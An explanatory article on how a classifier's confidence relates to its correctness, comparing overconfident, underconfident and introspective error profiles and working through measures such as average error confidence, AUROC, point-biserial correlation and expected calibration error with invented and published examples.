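# Overconfident, underconfident and introspective classifiers: how confidence relates to correctness

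## What a classifier's confidence is, and three ways its errors can fall

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a patch of a street photograph as traffic light or background. Many classifiers also return a probability for every class, and the probability of the class they pick serves as their confidence in the answer. Users want to act on the high-confidence answers and check the rest, but they can't tell from the classifier's accuracy alone whether they can rely on its confidence in this way.

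Engineers build a classifier by adjusting a program's internal numbers until its output fits the training data, a collection of cases labelled with the correct class. They then evaluate it on test data, which are also labelled but were not used in training. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right. Test data also let engineers compare the classifier's confidence in each answer with whether that answer is correct. In daily use, only the confidence is visible.

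In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), four Oxford roboticists, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, ran five traffic-light detectors on the same window of a street image. The window contained a light, but all five detectors labelled it background, two with considerable uncertainty and three with high confidence. A tally of right and wrong answers counts all five misses the same. But a self-driving car can respond to an uncertain answer by slowing down, gathering more data or querying a human operator, while a confident "background" gives it no reason to do any of these things.

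### From class probabilities to one score

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe a classifier's raw output in the standard way, as a list of scores, one per class, that are each between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The confidence is usually the highest of these scores, and Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, define it this way, with the predicted class being the one that has that score.

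With two classes, this score cannot fall below 0.5. If a program gives probability p to "traffic light" and 1 − p to "background", its confidence is the larger of the two. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) computes confidence this way for models that give yes-or-no verdicts. With 100 classes, the minimum is 0.01. A confidence of 0.5 therefore means that the program rates both classes equally likely when there are two, but it may mean a fairly strong preference when there are 100.

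The other common method uses the whole list. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. For k classes with probabilities p₁ to pₖ it is

H = −(p₁ logₖ p₁ + p₂ logₖ p₂ + … + pₖ logₖ pₖ),

where the logarithm has base k and a class with probability 0 adds nothing. The choice of base keeps H between 0, when one class has all the probability, and 1, when every class has the same. For a two-class output of 0.9 and 0.1 the logarithms have base 2:

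H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469.

For an output of 0.5 and 0.5, each term is 0.5, so H = 1. Because entropy measures uncertainty, Mund, Triebel and Cremers define the confidence score as one minus the entropy in *Active Online Confidence Boosting for Efficient Object Classification*. The output of 0.9 and 0.1 then has a confidence of 0.531, and the output of 0.5 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.

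So the same answer can have a confidence of 0.9 or 0.53 depending on the method, and figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one. The two methods always rank answers in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are three or more. For example, an output of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has a normalised entropy of 0.63, and an output of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 has one of 0.91. The second is more confident by highest probability, but the first is more confident by entropy because it gives one class a probability of zero. From here on, confidence means the highest class probability unless the text specifies entropy.

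A confidence score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability in any strong sense. A support vector machine, one of the types of classifier Grimmett and colleagues tested, finds a boundary between two classes and measures how far a case lies from it. A separate step, Platt's method, then fits a curve that converts this distance to a number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues instead asked a general-purpose language model to state probabilities along with its verdict. Both kinds of number are called confidence, and both need to be checked against test data to see how well they match how often the classifier is correct.

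### What precision and recall leave out

Roboticists in 2013 mostly judged classifiers by precision and recall, which both concern one class of interest, such as traffic lights. Precision is the share of the windows labelled "traffic light" that contain one, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of the real traffic lights that the classifier found, so it falls when the classifier misses some.

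Two classifiers can have the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rates on the two classes, but very different precision and recall. Liu and colleagues tested models on spotting statements that a source text does not support, and two of them, pplx and gpt-6-sol, both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. But pplx missed 31.5% of the unsupported statements and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the supported ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Given the number of items in the test, pplx had a precision of about 0.92 and a recall of about 0.69, while gpt-6-sol had a precision of about 0.64 and a recall of about 0.94.

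Neither precision nor recall reflects how confident a classifier was in each answer. A miss at a confidence of 0.51 lowers recall by as much as a miss at 0.99. On a test with 1,000 traffic lights and 1,000 patches of background, the five detectors of Grimmett and colleagues had precisions between 0.963 and 0.982 and recalls between 0.909 and 0.931. Each detector missed between 69 and 91 lights, but these figures don't show how many of the misses were confident.

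Engineers also draw precision against recall as a curve, by varying the probability at which the classifier switches from "background" to "traffic light". This curve depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If every score moved closer to 0 or 1 while the order stayed the same, the curve would not change, even though the classifier would be more confident in every error. Grimmett and colleagues also drew this curve and found all five detectors about equal on it.

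They concluded that robotics needed a further criterion, which they named introspection. They argued for preferring a classifier that is uncertain when it makes mistakes and certain when it is right over one whose confidence is similarly high in both cases. They still considered high precision and recall desirable, but not sufficient.

The meaning of "introspective" has since varied slightly, even within the same group. In *Confidence Boosting*, Triebel, Grimmett and Posner describe a classifier that is very often correct when it is certain, and incorrect only when it is uncertain. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues (2013) describe something closer to a mechanism, in which the classifier moderates its predictions by an estimate of how well placed it is to make them. The longer journal paper by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, *Introspective Classification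 for Robot Perception*, combines the two ideas by taking the pattern in *Confidence Boosting* as the goal and adding, as a key ingredient, that uncertainty should grow as a case gets further from the training data. In research on self-driving cars, "introspection" can also mean a separate monitor that checks the perception system for errors while the car is running.

The pattern makes the better definition because anyone with test data can check it without inspecting the program. Expecting a classifier never to be confident when wrong is probably too much, so the definition requires only that an introspective classifier be mostly confident when right and mostly uncertain when wrong. The term does not imply that the program examines itself.

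### The profiles as pairs of histograms

A classifier's error profile is a pair of histograms of its confidence on test answers, one for the correct answers and one for the wrong ones. Three shapes matter most. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for three two-class classifiers, each of which labels 100 test images and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. It gives the number of answers in each band of confidence.

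| Profile | Answers | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 80 correct | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 52 |
| | 20 wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Underconfident | 80 correct | 52 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| | 20 wrong | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Introspective | 80 correct | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 52 |
| | 20 wrong | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the overconfident profile, wrong answers have about the same high confidence as correct ones. Both histograms are concentrated on the right, with 65% of the answers in each group above 0.9. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recent systems, generally finding no clear distinction between the models' confidence distributions for correct and wrong answers.

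In the underconfident profile, both histograms are concentrated on the left, so confidence is about as low for correct answers as for wrong ones. In the introspective profile, the correct answers are on the right and most of the errors are on the left.

The underconfident and introspective classifiers have identical rows for wrong answers, so you can't tell them apart by looking only at their errors. In both, the errors fall at uncertain values. This is evidence that a classifier "knows when it doesn't know" only if its correct answers do not fall there too.

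Suppose a person checks every image with a confidence below 0.7. With the introspective classifier, she checks 23 images and catches 17 of the 20 errors. With the underconfident one, she catches the same 17 errors but has to check 85 images. With the overconfident one, she checks 8 images, catches 2 errors and misses the other 18. Changing the cut-off does not fix the underconfident or the overconfident classifier, because neither one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In both, errors make up about a fifth of the images in the confidence bands where most images lie.

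*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) gives an extreme real example, a failed training run in which a classifier's output collapsed until all the classes had nearly equal probability. The classifier was being trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the same as guessing. Its errors were about as uncertain as possible, but so were its few correct answers. The paper recommends drawing separate confidence histograms for correct and wrong answers, and checking whether correct answers dominate at high confidence while wrong ones cluster at lower confidence.

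Less extreme cases are harder to judge by eye. Mund and colleagues changed a training method to make its errors less confident. On one of their datasets, of DNA sequences, the histogram of errors moved left as intended, but so did the histogram of correct answers. The change still counts as an improvement because the errors moved further, but a plot of the errors alone would have exaggerated it.

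Correct answers with low confidence and wrong answers with high confidence can also have different causes. *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (2026) reports a manual inspection of both. Many of the uncertain correct predictions concerned patients close to the cut-off that doctors use to define a response to treatment, so the low confidence partly reflected a borderline label and was sometimes appropriate. Closeness to the cut-off could not explain the confident errors, which the researchers treated as possible model failures worth investigating further.

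The table leaves out a fourth combination, in which the classifier is uncertain when it is correct and confident when it is wrong. Mund and colleagues point out that the definitions allow it.

### Two meanings of "overconfident"

So far "overconfident" has described the errors. Mund and colleagues use it for the average confidence of the wrong answers, and *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling* uses it similarly when it warns of predictions that are both wrong and highly certain. In much of the literature, though, a classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy justifies. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts an event with probability 0.9 when the event happens only 80% of the time. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applies the idea to a whole group of answers by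 subtracting accuracy from average confidence. This difference is the confidence gap, and a positive gap means the classifier is overconfident.

Neither meaning implies the other. A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has a confidence gap of zero, but its profile is overconfident because its errors have the same high confidence as its correct answers. If each answer from the introspective classifier in the table has a confidence in the middle of its band, the average confidence is 0.835 and the accuracy is 0.80. Measured by the gap, that classifier is overconfident by 3.5 percentage points, even though 17 of its 20 errors have a confidence below 0.7.

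Wenger and colleagues give a reason why the first kind is sometimes impossible to remove. Suppose that even with perfect knowledge of the evidence, the most likely class has a probability of only 75%. If a classifier always picks that class with a confidence of 0.75, its confidence matches its accuracy, but its errors still have a confidence of 0.75. If it uses a confidence of 0.9 instead, its errors have a confidence of 0.9, and its confidence also exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

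When a paper calls a model overconfident, it is therefore worth checking whether the researchers averaged the model's confidence over its errors or over all its answers. Below, "overconfident profile" refers to confident errors, and "positive confidence gap" refers to average confidence above accuracy.

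## Measuring the relation between confidence and correctness

A pair of histograms makes an extreme profile easy to see, but it isn't enough to tell which of two similar classifiers has the better profile. Researchers use summary numbers for that, but a classifier that ranks best by one common measure can rank near the bottom by another. An invented example with five classifiers shows where the measures disagree.

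### From test answers to histograms

Every measure starts from the same record of each test case's true class, chosen class and full list of class probabilities. You need the full list because some measures, such as entropy, use all the probabilities, while others use only the highest. You then mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and draw the two histograms.

Classifiers usually make fewer errors than correct predictions, so the bars for errors may be too short to read in a plot of raw counts. Dividing each bar by the size of its group fixes this. Triebel and colleagues scaled their histograms this way, so the bars in each add up to 1. But a tall bar may then represent only two errors, so it helps to print the counts beside the plot.

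The width of the bars also matters. Wenger and colleagues used 100 bins because, with 15 equal bins between 0 and 1, most of the confidence scores from their image-recognition networks fell into one or two. If a classifier gave most of its correct answers a confidence of 0.99 and most of its errors 0.95, these scores would all fall into the same bar with 15 bins, and the difference between them wouldn't show.

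### Five classifiers with the same accuracy

Each of the five classifiers sorts 1,000 test cases into ten classes and gets 200 wrong. They use only one or two confidence values each, so you can check every figure by hand.

| Classifier | Higher-confidence answers | Lower-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 950 at 0.9 (185 wrong) | 50 at 0.5 (15 wrong) |
| B | 50 at 0.9 (5 wrong) | 950 at 0.5 (195 wrong) |
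| C | 750 at 0.9 (75 wrong) | 250 at 0.5 (125 wrong) |
| D | 1,000 at 0.8 (200 wrong) | none |
| E | 750 at 0.99 (75 wrong) | 250 at 0.95 (125 wrong) |

A has an overconfident profile, with 92.5% of its errors and 95.6% of its correct answers at a confidence of 0.9. B has an underconfident profile, with 97.5% of its errors and 94.4% of its correct answers at 0.5. C is introspective, but far from perfectly. It has 84.4% of its correct answers at 0.9 and 62.5% of its errors at 0.5, though the other 75 errors are also at 0.9. D gives every answer the same confidence, so its scores can't help find the errors. E makes the same predictions as C, but replaces 0.9 with 0.99 and 0.5 with 0.95.

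These are the values of the measures, which the rest of the section explains:

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on errors, o | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.965 |
| Doubt on correct answers, u | 0.118 | 0.478 | 0.163 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Errors with confidence of 0.5 or less | 7.5% | 97.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.734 | 0.5 | 0.734 |
| Point-biserial correlation | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.433 | undefined | 0.433 |
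| Simplified correlation | 0.143 | 0.143 | 1.083 | undefined | 1.083 |

### Average confidence on errors and average doubt on correct answers

Mund and colleagues introduced a pair of averages in 2015. The first, o, is the average confidence of the wrong answers. The second, u, is the average of one minus confidence over the correct answers. For C,

o = (75 × 0.9 + 125 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.65,

u = (675 × 0.1 + 125 × 0.5) / 800 ≈ 0.163.

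Lower is better for both o and u, but neither is very informative alone. B has the lowest o of the five, and only its u of 0.478 shows that it is almost as uncertain about its correct answers as about its errors. E has the lowest u but the highest o.

No single value of o is good for every task. A classifier that gives every answer the same confidence c has o = c and u = 1 − c, which add up to 1, as they do for D. The sum drops below 1 only if correct answers are more confident on average than wrong ones. The sum is about 0.81 for C, 0.98 for E and 0.99 for both A and B. In the task that Wenger and colleagues describe, where the most likely class has a 75% chance, a confidence of 0.75 gives u = 0.25. Raising the confidence to 0.9 lowers u to 0.1 but raises o by the same amount, so one of the two can fall only if the other rises.

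Values of o from different papers may not be comparable at all. Wenger and colleagues calculate o and u from the highest class probability, while Mund and colleagues use one minus an uncertainty. Besides normalised entropy, they offer a second kind of uncertainty, the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest, and they don't state which of the two they used for their published values of o. The choice makes a large difference, and so does the way the classifier spreads the rest of its probability. For C, there are two extreme cases. The rest may be spread evenly over the other nine classes, or it may all go to one of them:

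| How confidence is calculated | o and u, rest spread evenly | o and u, rest on one class |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.65 and 0.16 | 0.65 and 0.16 |
| One minus normalised entropy | 0.42 and 0.32 | 0.76 and 0.17 |
| One minus the ratio of second to first | 0.93 and 0.03 | 0.33 and 0.25 |

The same predictions with the same top probabilities can therefore have an o anywhere from 0.33 to 0.93. One published figure confirms that the two papers use different scales. Mund and colleagues report an average o of 0.1629 for their own method on laser scans of a car park with six classes of object. An o that low is impossible under the other definition, because the highest of six probabilities that add up to 1 must be at least one sixth, or about 0.1667.

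Averages also don't show the shape of the histograms. Suppose another classifier gave all its errors a confidence of exactly 0.65 and all its correct answers 0.8375. It would have the same o and u as C, but a cut-off at 0.7 would separate its errors from its correct answers, while 75 of C's errors would pass. If one confident error can do great damage, those 75 errors matter more than the average.

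### Errors inside a widening window

Grimmett and colleagues measured more directly how errors were distributed by confidence. Their two-class detectors output the probability that an image contained the object, and the decision changed at 0.5. They widened a window around 0.5 in both directions and recorded the share of all errors inside it. When the window reaches 0.1 on each side, it contains the errors with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which are those with a confidence below 0.6. If the share of errors, plotted against the window's width, rises steeply and then levels off, most errors had low confidence.

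With ten classes, the share of errors at or below a rising confidence threshold serves the same purpose as a window, which would have no single probability to centre on. At a threshold of 0.5, this share is 97.5% for B and 62.5% for C. B looks better than C by this measure, as it did by o, because both use only the wrong answers.

The same problem arose with a real classifier. Grimmett and colleagues included a random forest of 500 decision trees, which uses the share of trees voting for a class as its probability. These probabilities were rarely far from 0.5 for any image, yet the forest's error curve came close to the ideal shape on all three datasets. The original paper counted this as evidence of introspection. In a later correction, they wrote that the forest avoids serious errors only because it is uncertain about every decision.

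The correction also added two simulated classifiers as a baseline, both wrong 25% of the time. One is equally likely to be wrong whatever probability it gives, and the other is wrong only when its probability is near 0.5. Readers can compare a real classifier's curve with these two to see whether its errors are more or less confident than they would be if confidence and correctness were unrelated. By that standard, the support vector machines and LogitBoost, a classifier that adds up many simple rules, were overconfident.

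An older experiment has an even clearer case of doubt that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Experimental Comparison of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, Schetinin, Partridge and colleagues called an answer confident if nearly all the trees in an ensemble (for example, 99%) agreed on it. Their Bayesian ensemble, which samples trees according to how well they explain the training data, was right 81% of the time on a dataset called Sonar, but none of its answers, right or wrong, were confident.

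Drawing the same curve for the correct answers fixes this. At a threshold of 0.5, B's window contains 97.5% of its errors and 94.4% of its correct answers, while C's contains 62.5% and 15.6%. Mund and colleagues combined the two curves in one plot. For each threshold, the horizontal axis shows the share of errors below it and the vertical axis shows the share of correct answers above it. The closer the curve comes to the upper right corner, the more errors a user can catch without checking correct answers. With a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, A is at (7.5%, 95.6%), B at (97.5%, 5.6%) and C at (62.5%, 84.4%).

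### AUROC and what it leaves out

The area under that plot, called the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (*Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, 2024). *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses the AUROC to compare several confidence scores for the same X-ray decisions. It counts ties as half and takes an AUROC of 0.5 to mean that a confidence score has no information about correctness.

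C has 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. In 675 × 125 = 84,375 of them, the correct answer is at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.5. In another 66,250 pairs the two confidences are equal. So

AUROC = (84,375 + 66,250 / 2) / 160,000 ≈ 0.734.

For a classifier with only two confidence values, AUROC is the average of the share of errors given the lower value and the share of correct answers given the higher one. A averages 7.5% and 95.6%, and B averages 97.5% and 5.6%, so both have an AUROC of about 51.6%. This shows that neither separates its errors well, but it can't show which one is dangerous. A person who acts on every answer given with 0.9 confidence accepts 185 errors from A and 5 from B.

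C and E also have the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example in which two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 and a wrong answer has 0.1. The AUROC is a perfect 1, regardless of how accurate the scores are as probabilities. The paper also includes a hypothetical case of 10,000 answers with confidences of at most 0.001, where AUROC could still be perfect but the scores would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities.

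How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. Someone who picks a cut-off from test data can get as much from E as from C by checking every answer with confidence below 0.97, but someone who reads 0.95 as near certainty will accept 125 errors that C would have marked as doubtful. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) therefore treats accuracy, the ranking of answers by confidence, and calibration as three separate properties. It argues that the first two are needed to judge how well a classifier's failures can be detected, and that calibration is usually a separate task.

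Critics have also objected that a less accurate classifier can have a higher AUROC. Ding and colleagues argued this in 2019 with a partly artificial experiment that changed predictions but kept their confidence scores the same. The same effect would occur with C if its 125 correct answers with confidence 0.5 all became wrong and no confidence changed. Its accuracy would fall from 80% to 67.5%, but its AUROC would rise from 0.734 to 0.885.

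*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) replies that a confidence score would not normally stay the same when the prediction changes. It also argues that the altered classifier does estimate its uncertainty better. This second reply seems right for the altered C, where every answer at 0.5 is wrong, so low confidence always indicates an error. The paper then tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy, and the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy across all 523 was 0.03. So in practice, less accurate models did not tend to have higher AUROC, but AUROC also can't replace accuracy. The altered C makes 325 errors instead of 200, and most users would rather have the original.

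AUROC can also hide differences in one part of the confidence range. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) constructs two confidence histograms with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78. These values are nearly equal, even though the second histogram has a group of very accurate answers, which would be useful to someone who needs only a few answers but needs them to be correct.

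Measures that use a single threshold have the opposite weakness, because they depend on what happens near one point of the curve. FPR95, for example, sets the threshold so that 95% of the correct answers pass and reports the share of errors that also pass. At a threshold of 0.9, 95.6% of A's correct answers pass, along with 92.5% of its errors. Only 84.4% of C's correct answers pass at 0.9, so its threshold has to drop to 0.5, where every error passes. A therefore looks better than C by FPR95. Real classifiers usually have many more confidence values, so the jump is rarely this abrupt.

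### The point-biserial correlation

Triebel and colleagues wanted one number for how introspective a classifier is, and in 2013 they proposed the point-biserial correlation, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no variable to a continuous one. Here it relates being wrong to being uncertain:

r = ((m₁ − m₂) / s) × √(n₁n₂ / n²).

In this formula, m₁ is the average uncertainty of the wrong answers, m₂ is that of the correct ones, and s is the standard deviation of the uncertainty over all answers. The numbers of wrong and correct answers are n₁ and n₂, and n is their total. A positive value means wrong answers are more uncertain on average, and the maximum is 1.

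They used normalised entropy as the uncertainty. The example uses one minus confidence instead, which gives the same r here as long as all answers with the same confidence also have the same entropy. For C, m₁ = 0.35, m₂ = 0.1625 and s = 0.173, so the first factor is 1.083. The second factor is √(200 × 800) / 1,000 = 0.4, so r = 1.083 × 0.4 = 0.433.

When m₁, m₂, o and u are all computed from the same uncertainty, the difference m₁ − m₂ equals 1 − o − u, so o and u already measure the separation used in the correlation. The correlation divides this separation by the spread of all the scores and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on accuracy, and both steps can mislead.

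Accuracy strongly affects the correlation. If C's two histograms keep their shapes while the share of errors changes, the correlation is 0.48 with 50% errors, 0.43 with 20% and 0.18 with 2%, while o, u and AUROC stay the same. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a lower correlation than a less accurate one, even though its confidence separates right from wrong equally well.

The correlation also depends on how spread out the scores are. Half of C's 250 answers at 0.5 are wrong. If 120 of them were moved down to 0.3 and another 120 up to 0.7, with half of each group wrong, the wider spread would lower the correlation from 0.433 to 0.377 without changing o, u or AUROC. D's scores have no spread, so its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

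Triebel and colleagues noted that the range of the correlation shrinks when right and wrong answers are very unbalanced. Mund and colleagues, including Triebel, later called the correlation too restrictive, said that it applies only when the numbers of right and wrong answers are roughly balanced, and replaced it with o and u. This is a serious objection, because a classifier good enough to use makes few errors. The correlation can still compare equally accurate classifiers, such as those in the table, as long as each classifier's scores vary. In the table, however, it has no value for D and ranks the other four exactly as AUROC does.

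### A score calculated without errors

To avoid the shrinking range, Triebel and colleagues dropped the second factor and kept only (m₁ − m₂) / s. This simplified correlation has no fixed maximum. Since r can't exceed 1, it can't exceed 1 / √(n₁n₂ / n²), which is 2.5 with 20% errors and about 20 with one error in 400. It still depends on accuracy, but in the opposite direction. If C's share of errors fell to 2% and its histograms kept their shapes, its simplified correlation would rise from 1.08 to 1.26.

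They used this score to compare six classifiers that distinguished stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. Two were Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many possible boundaries between the classes, and two were support vector machines, which use a single boundary. The other two were LogitBoost and their own method, Confidence Boosting.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Simplified correlation |
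|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, curved boundary | 1.000 | −0.720 |
| Gaussian process, straight boundary | 1.000 | −0.863 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 1.000 | −0.959 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 1.000 | −1.270 |
| LogitBoost | 1.000 | −196,189.581 |
| Confidence Boosting | 0.997 | 9.113 |

They read the table as evidence that error and uncertainty are more strongly correlated in the Gaussian processes than in the matching support vector machines. But the first five classifiers made no errors. Grimmett and colleagues describe the same two-sign task with 400 test images, 200 of each sign, so even one error would lower accuracy to 0.9975. These five classifiers therefore have no wrong answers to average, and m₁ is undefined for them.

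The software may have entered zero for the missing average when it calculated the printed scores, which would explain why all five are negative. The score would then be −m₂ / s, which depends only on the correct answers and mainly reflects how uniform their uncertainty was. LogitBoost's extreme score would mean that its uncertainty was almost identical for every image, and would have nothing to do with overconfident errors. This explanation is a guess, but whatever the cause, scores from classifiers that made no errors can't describe how uncertain their errors are. Grimmett and colleagues later noted more generally that perfect results give no basis for judging a classifier's introspection unless it is also tested on truly alien data.

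The sixth score appears to rest on a single image, although this is calculated from the table and not stated in the paper. Confidence Boosting had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.995, which fits finding 199 of 200 signs with no false alarms. One error in 400 gives an accuracy of 0.9975, which matches the printed 0.997 if the last digit was cut off. On this reading, the score of 9.113 measures how many standard deviations more uncertain the classifier was about the one missed sign than about the other 399 images.

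Multiplying 9.113 by the dropped factor, √399 / 400 ≈ 0.05, gives an ordinary correlation of about 0.46. That is close to C's correlation of 0.433, although C's simplified score is only 1.083. Most of the gap between the simplified scores comes from how rare errors were, not from how well uncertainty indicated them.

### How uncertain the measures are when errors are few

A large test can still contain few errors, and o depends only on those. A classifier with C's profile but an accuracy of 98.4% makes 16 errors on 1,000 test cases. If 10 of them have confidence 0.5 and 6 have confidence 0.9, o is again 0.65. The standard deviation of these 16 confidences is 0.2, so the standard error is 0.2 / √16 = 0.05. The usual approximate 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.55 to 0.75. With C's 200 errors, the same formula gives 0.62 to 0.68.

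AUROC has the same problem, even though it uses the correct answers too. For a classifier with two confidence values, its standard error is

½ × √(x(1 − x) / n₁ + y(1 − y) / n₂),

where x is the share of errors at the lower value and y the share of correct answers at the higher one. With 16 errors and 984 correct answers, the first term under the root is 0.0146 and the second is 0.0001. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the errors, so adding more correct answers would hardly help. The 95% interval around 0.734 runs from about 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for the original C. A rival classifier with an AUROC of 0.80 might be better or might just have been lucky. Halving the interval takes four times as many errors, which at this accuracy means about 4,000 test cases.

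A classifier can look safe when it makes too few errors to show how often its errors are confident. On a dataset of voting records, Schetinin and colleagues report that the Bayesian ensemble had no confident errors. The test had 44 cases and the accuracy was 95.45%, so there were only two errors. Even if 84% of the ensemble's errors were confident in the long run, two errors would both be uncertain about 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the share of confident errors therefore runs from 0% to 84%.

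These intervals account only for the choice of test cases, but retraining the same kind of classifier can also change its profile. Schetinin and colleagues compared the Bayesian ensemble with a randomised one on artificial data with 1,000 test points. Both were right about 87% of the time. On average, the randomised ensemble was confidently wrong on 11.3% of the points (88% of its errors) and the Bayesian one on 2.3% (18% of its errors). The two ensembles were about equally accurate but differed much as A and C do.

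The researchers trained the randomised ensemble on five different parts of the data, and on some of them it was mostly uncertain. The interval for its share of confidently correct answers, which is two standard deviations wide by the paper's measure, spans 34.9 percentage points. An average profile like this may not describe any of the five runs. Fixing that requires several training runs, each with its own pair of histograms, rather than a larger test set.

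For comparisons, many researchers now use the bootstrap, which needs no special formula. They draw a new sample of the same size from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the measure, perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, used the bootstrap to test whether an extra signal improved a confidence score for language models. AUROC rose by 0.092 to 0.164 on four sets of questions, and the interval for each increase excluded zero.

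An interval reflects variation in whatever you resample. Bottman and colleagues resampled the differences for twelve models, so their intervals reflect how much the gain varies between models. To compare two particular classifiers on one test set, you would resample the test cases and calculate both AUROCs on every new sample. Both classifiers are then scored on the same hard cases, so the interval for the difference is often narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest.

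## Comparing the profile with calibration

To draw an error profile, you sort the test answers into right and wrong and look at the confidence in each group. To check calibration, you sort the answers by confidence and look at what fraction of each group is right. Both checks use the same test record, and simple formulas connect them, but a classifier can pass either one and fail the other.

### From the histograms to the reliability diagram

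A classifier is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of its answers that are right equals the confidence. Of the answers it gives at 0.7, 70% must be right. Wenger and colleagues use this definition, which covers only the class the classifier picks. Berta and colleagues use a stricter one that covers the full list of probabilities. If a classifier gives many images the list 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first class must be the true one for 70% of them, the second for 20% and the third for 10%. If the first class were the true one for 70% of these images and the third for the other 30%, the classifier would meet the first definition but not the second. The stricter definition is hard to check when there are many classes, because few test cases have similar lists, so researchers often use the first instead. From here on, calibration refers only to the chosen class.

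You can work out a classifier's calibration from its two histograms, as long as they show counts. At a confidence of 0.9, classifier A has 765 correct answers and 185 wrong ones, so 80.5% of its answers there are right. A plot of this share against confidence is a reliability diagram. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that confidence is too high. These are the points for the five classifiers:

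| Classifier | At the higher confidence | At the lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.5% right at 0.9 | 70% right at 0.5 |
| B | 90% right at 0.9 | 79.5% right at 0.5 |
| C | 90% right at 0.9 | 50% right at 0.5 |
| D | 80% right at 0.8 | none |
| E | 90% right at 0.99 | 50% right at 0.95 |

C and D are calibrated. A is too confident at 0.9 and not confident enough at 0.5, while E is too confident at both of its levels.

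The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. A's point at 0.5 is further from the diagonal than its point at 0.9, but it represents only 50 of the 1,000 answers. B has one point exactly on the diagonal, but that point also represents only 50 answers, and the points for the other 950 are far from the diagonal. A histogram of confidence under the diagram helps by showing these counts.

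You can't draw a reliability diagram from scaled histograms alone, because you also need the error rate. If C met harder cases and its error rate rose from 20% to 50% while both histograms kept their shapes, only 69% of its answers at 0.9 confidence would be right, and only 20% of those at 0.5. So a classifier with the same profile can be calibrated at one error rate and badly calibrated at another.

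### How bins change the estimate of ECE

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each confidence level weighted by its share of the answers. For A,

ECE = 0.95 × |0.9 − 0.805| + 0.05 × |0.5 − 0.7| ≈ 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

Unlike A, a real classifier may never give exactly the same score twice, which leaves only one answer at each score, too few to measure accuracy. Researchers therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 15 of equal width. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, then average the differences across bins.

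If the bins are too wide, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 500 answers at 0.94, of which 97% are right, and 500 at 0.99, of which 96% are right. Its confidence is off by 0.03 in both groups, so its true ECE is 0.03. With 15 bins, both groups fall into the last bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.965, so the estimated ECE is 0. Wenger and colleagues saw this underestimation with some of their networks when they used 15 bins.

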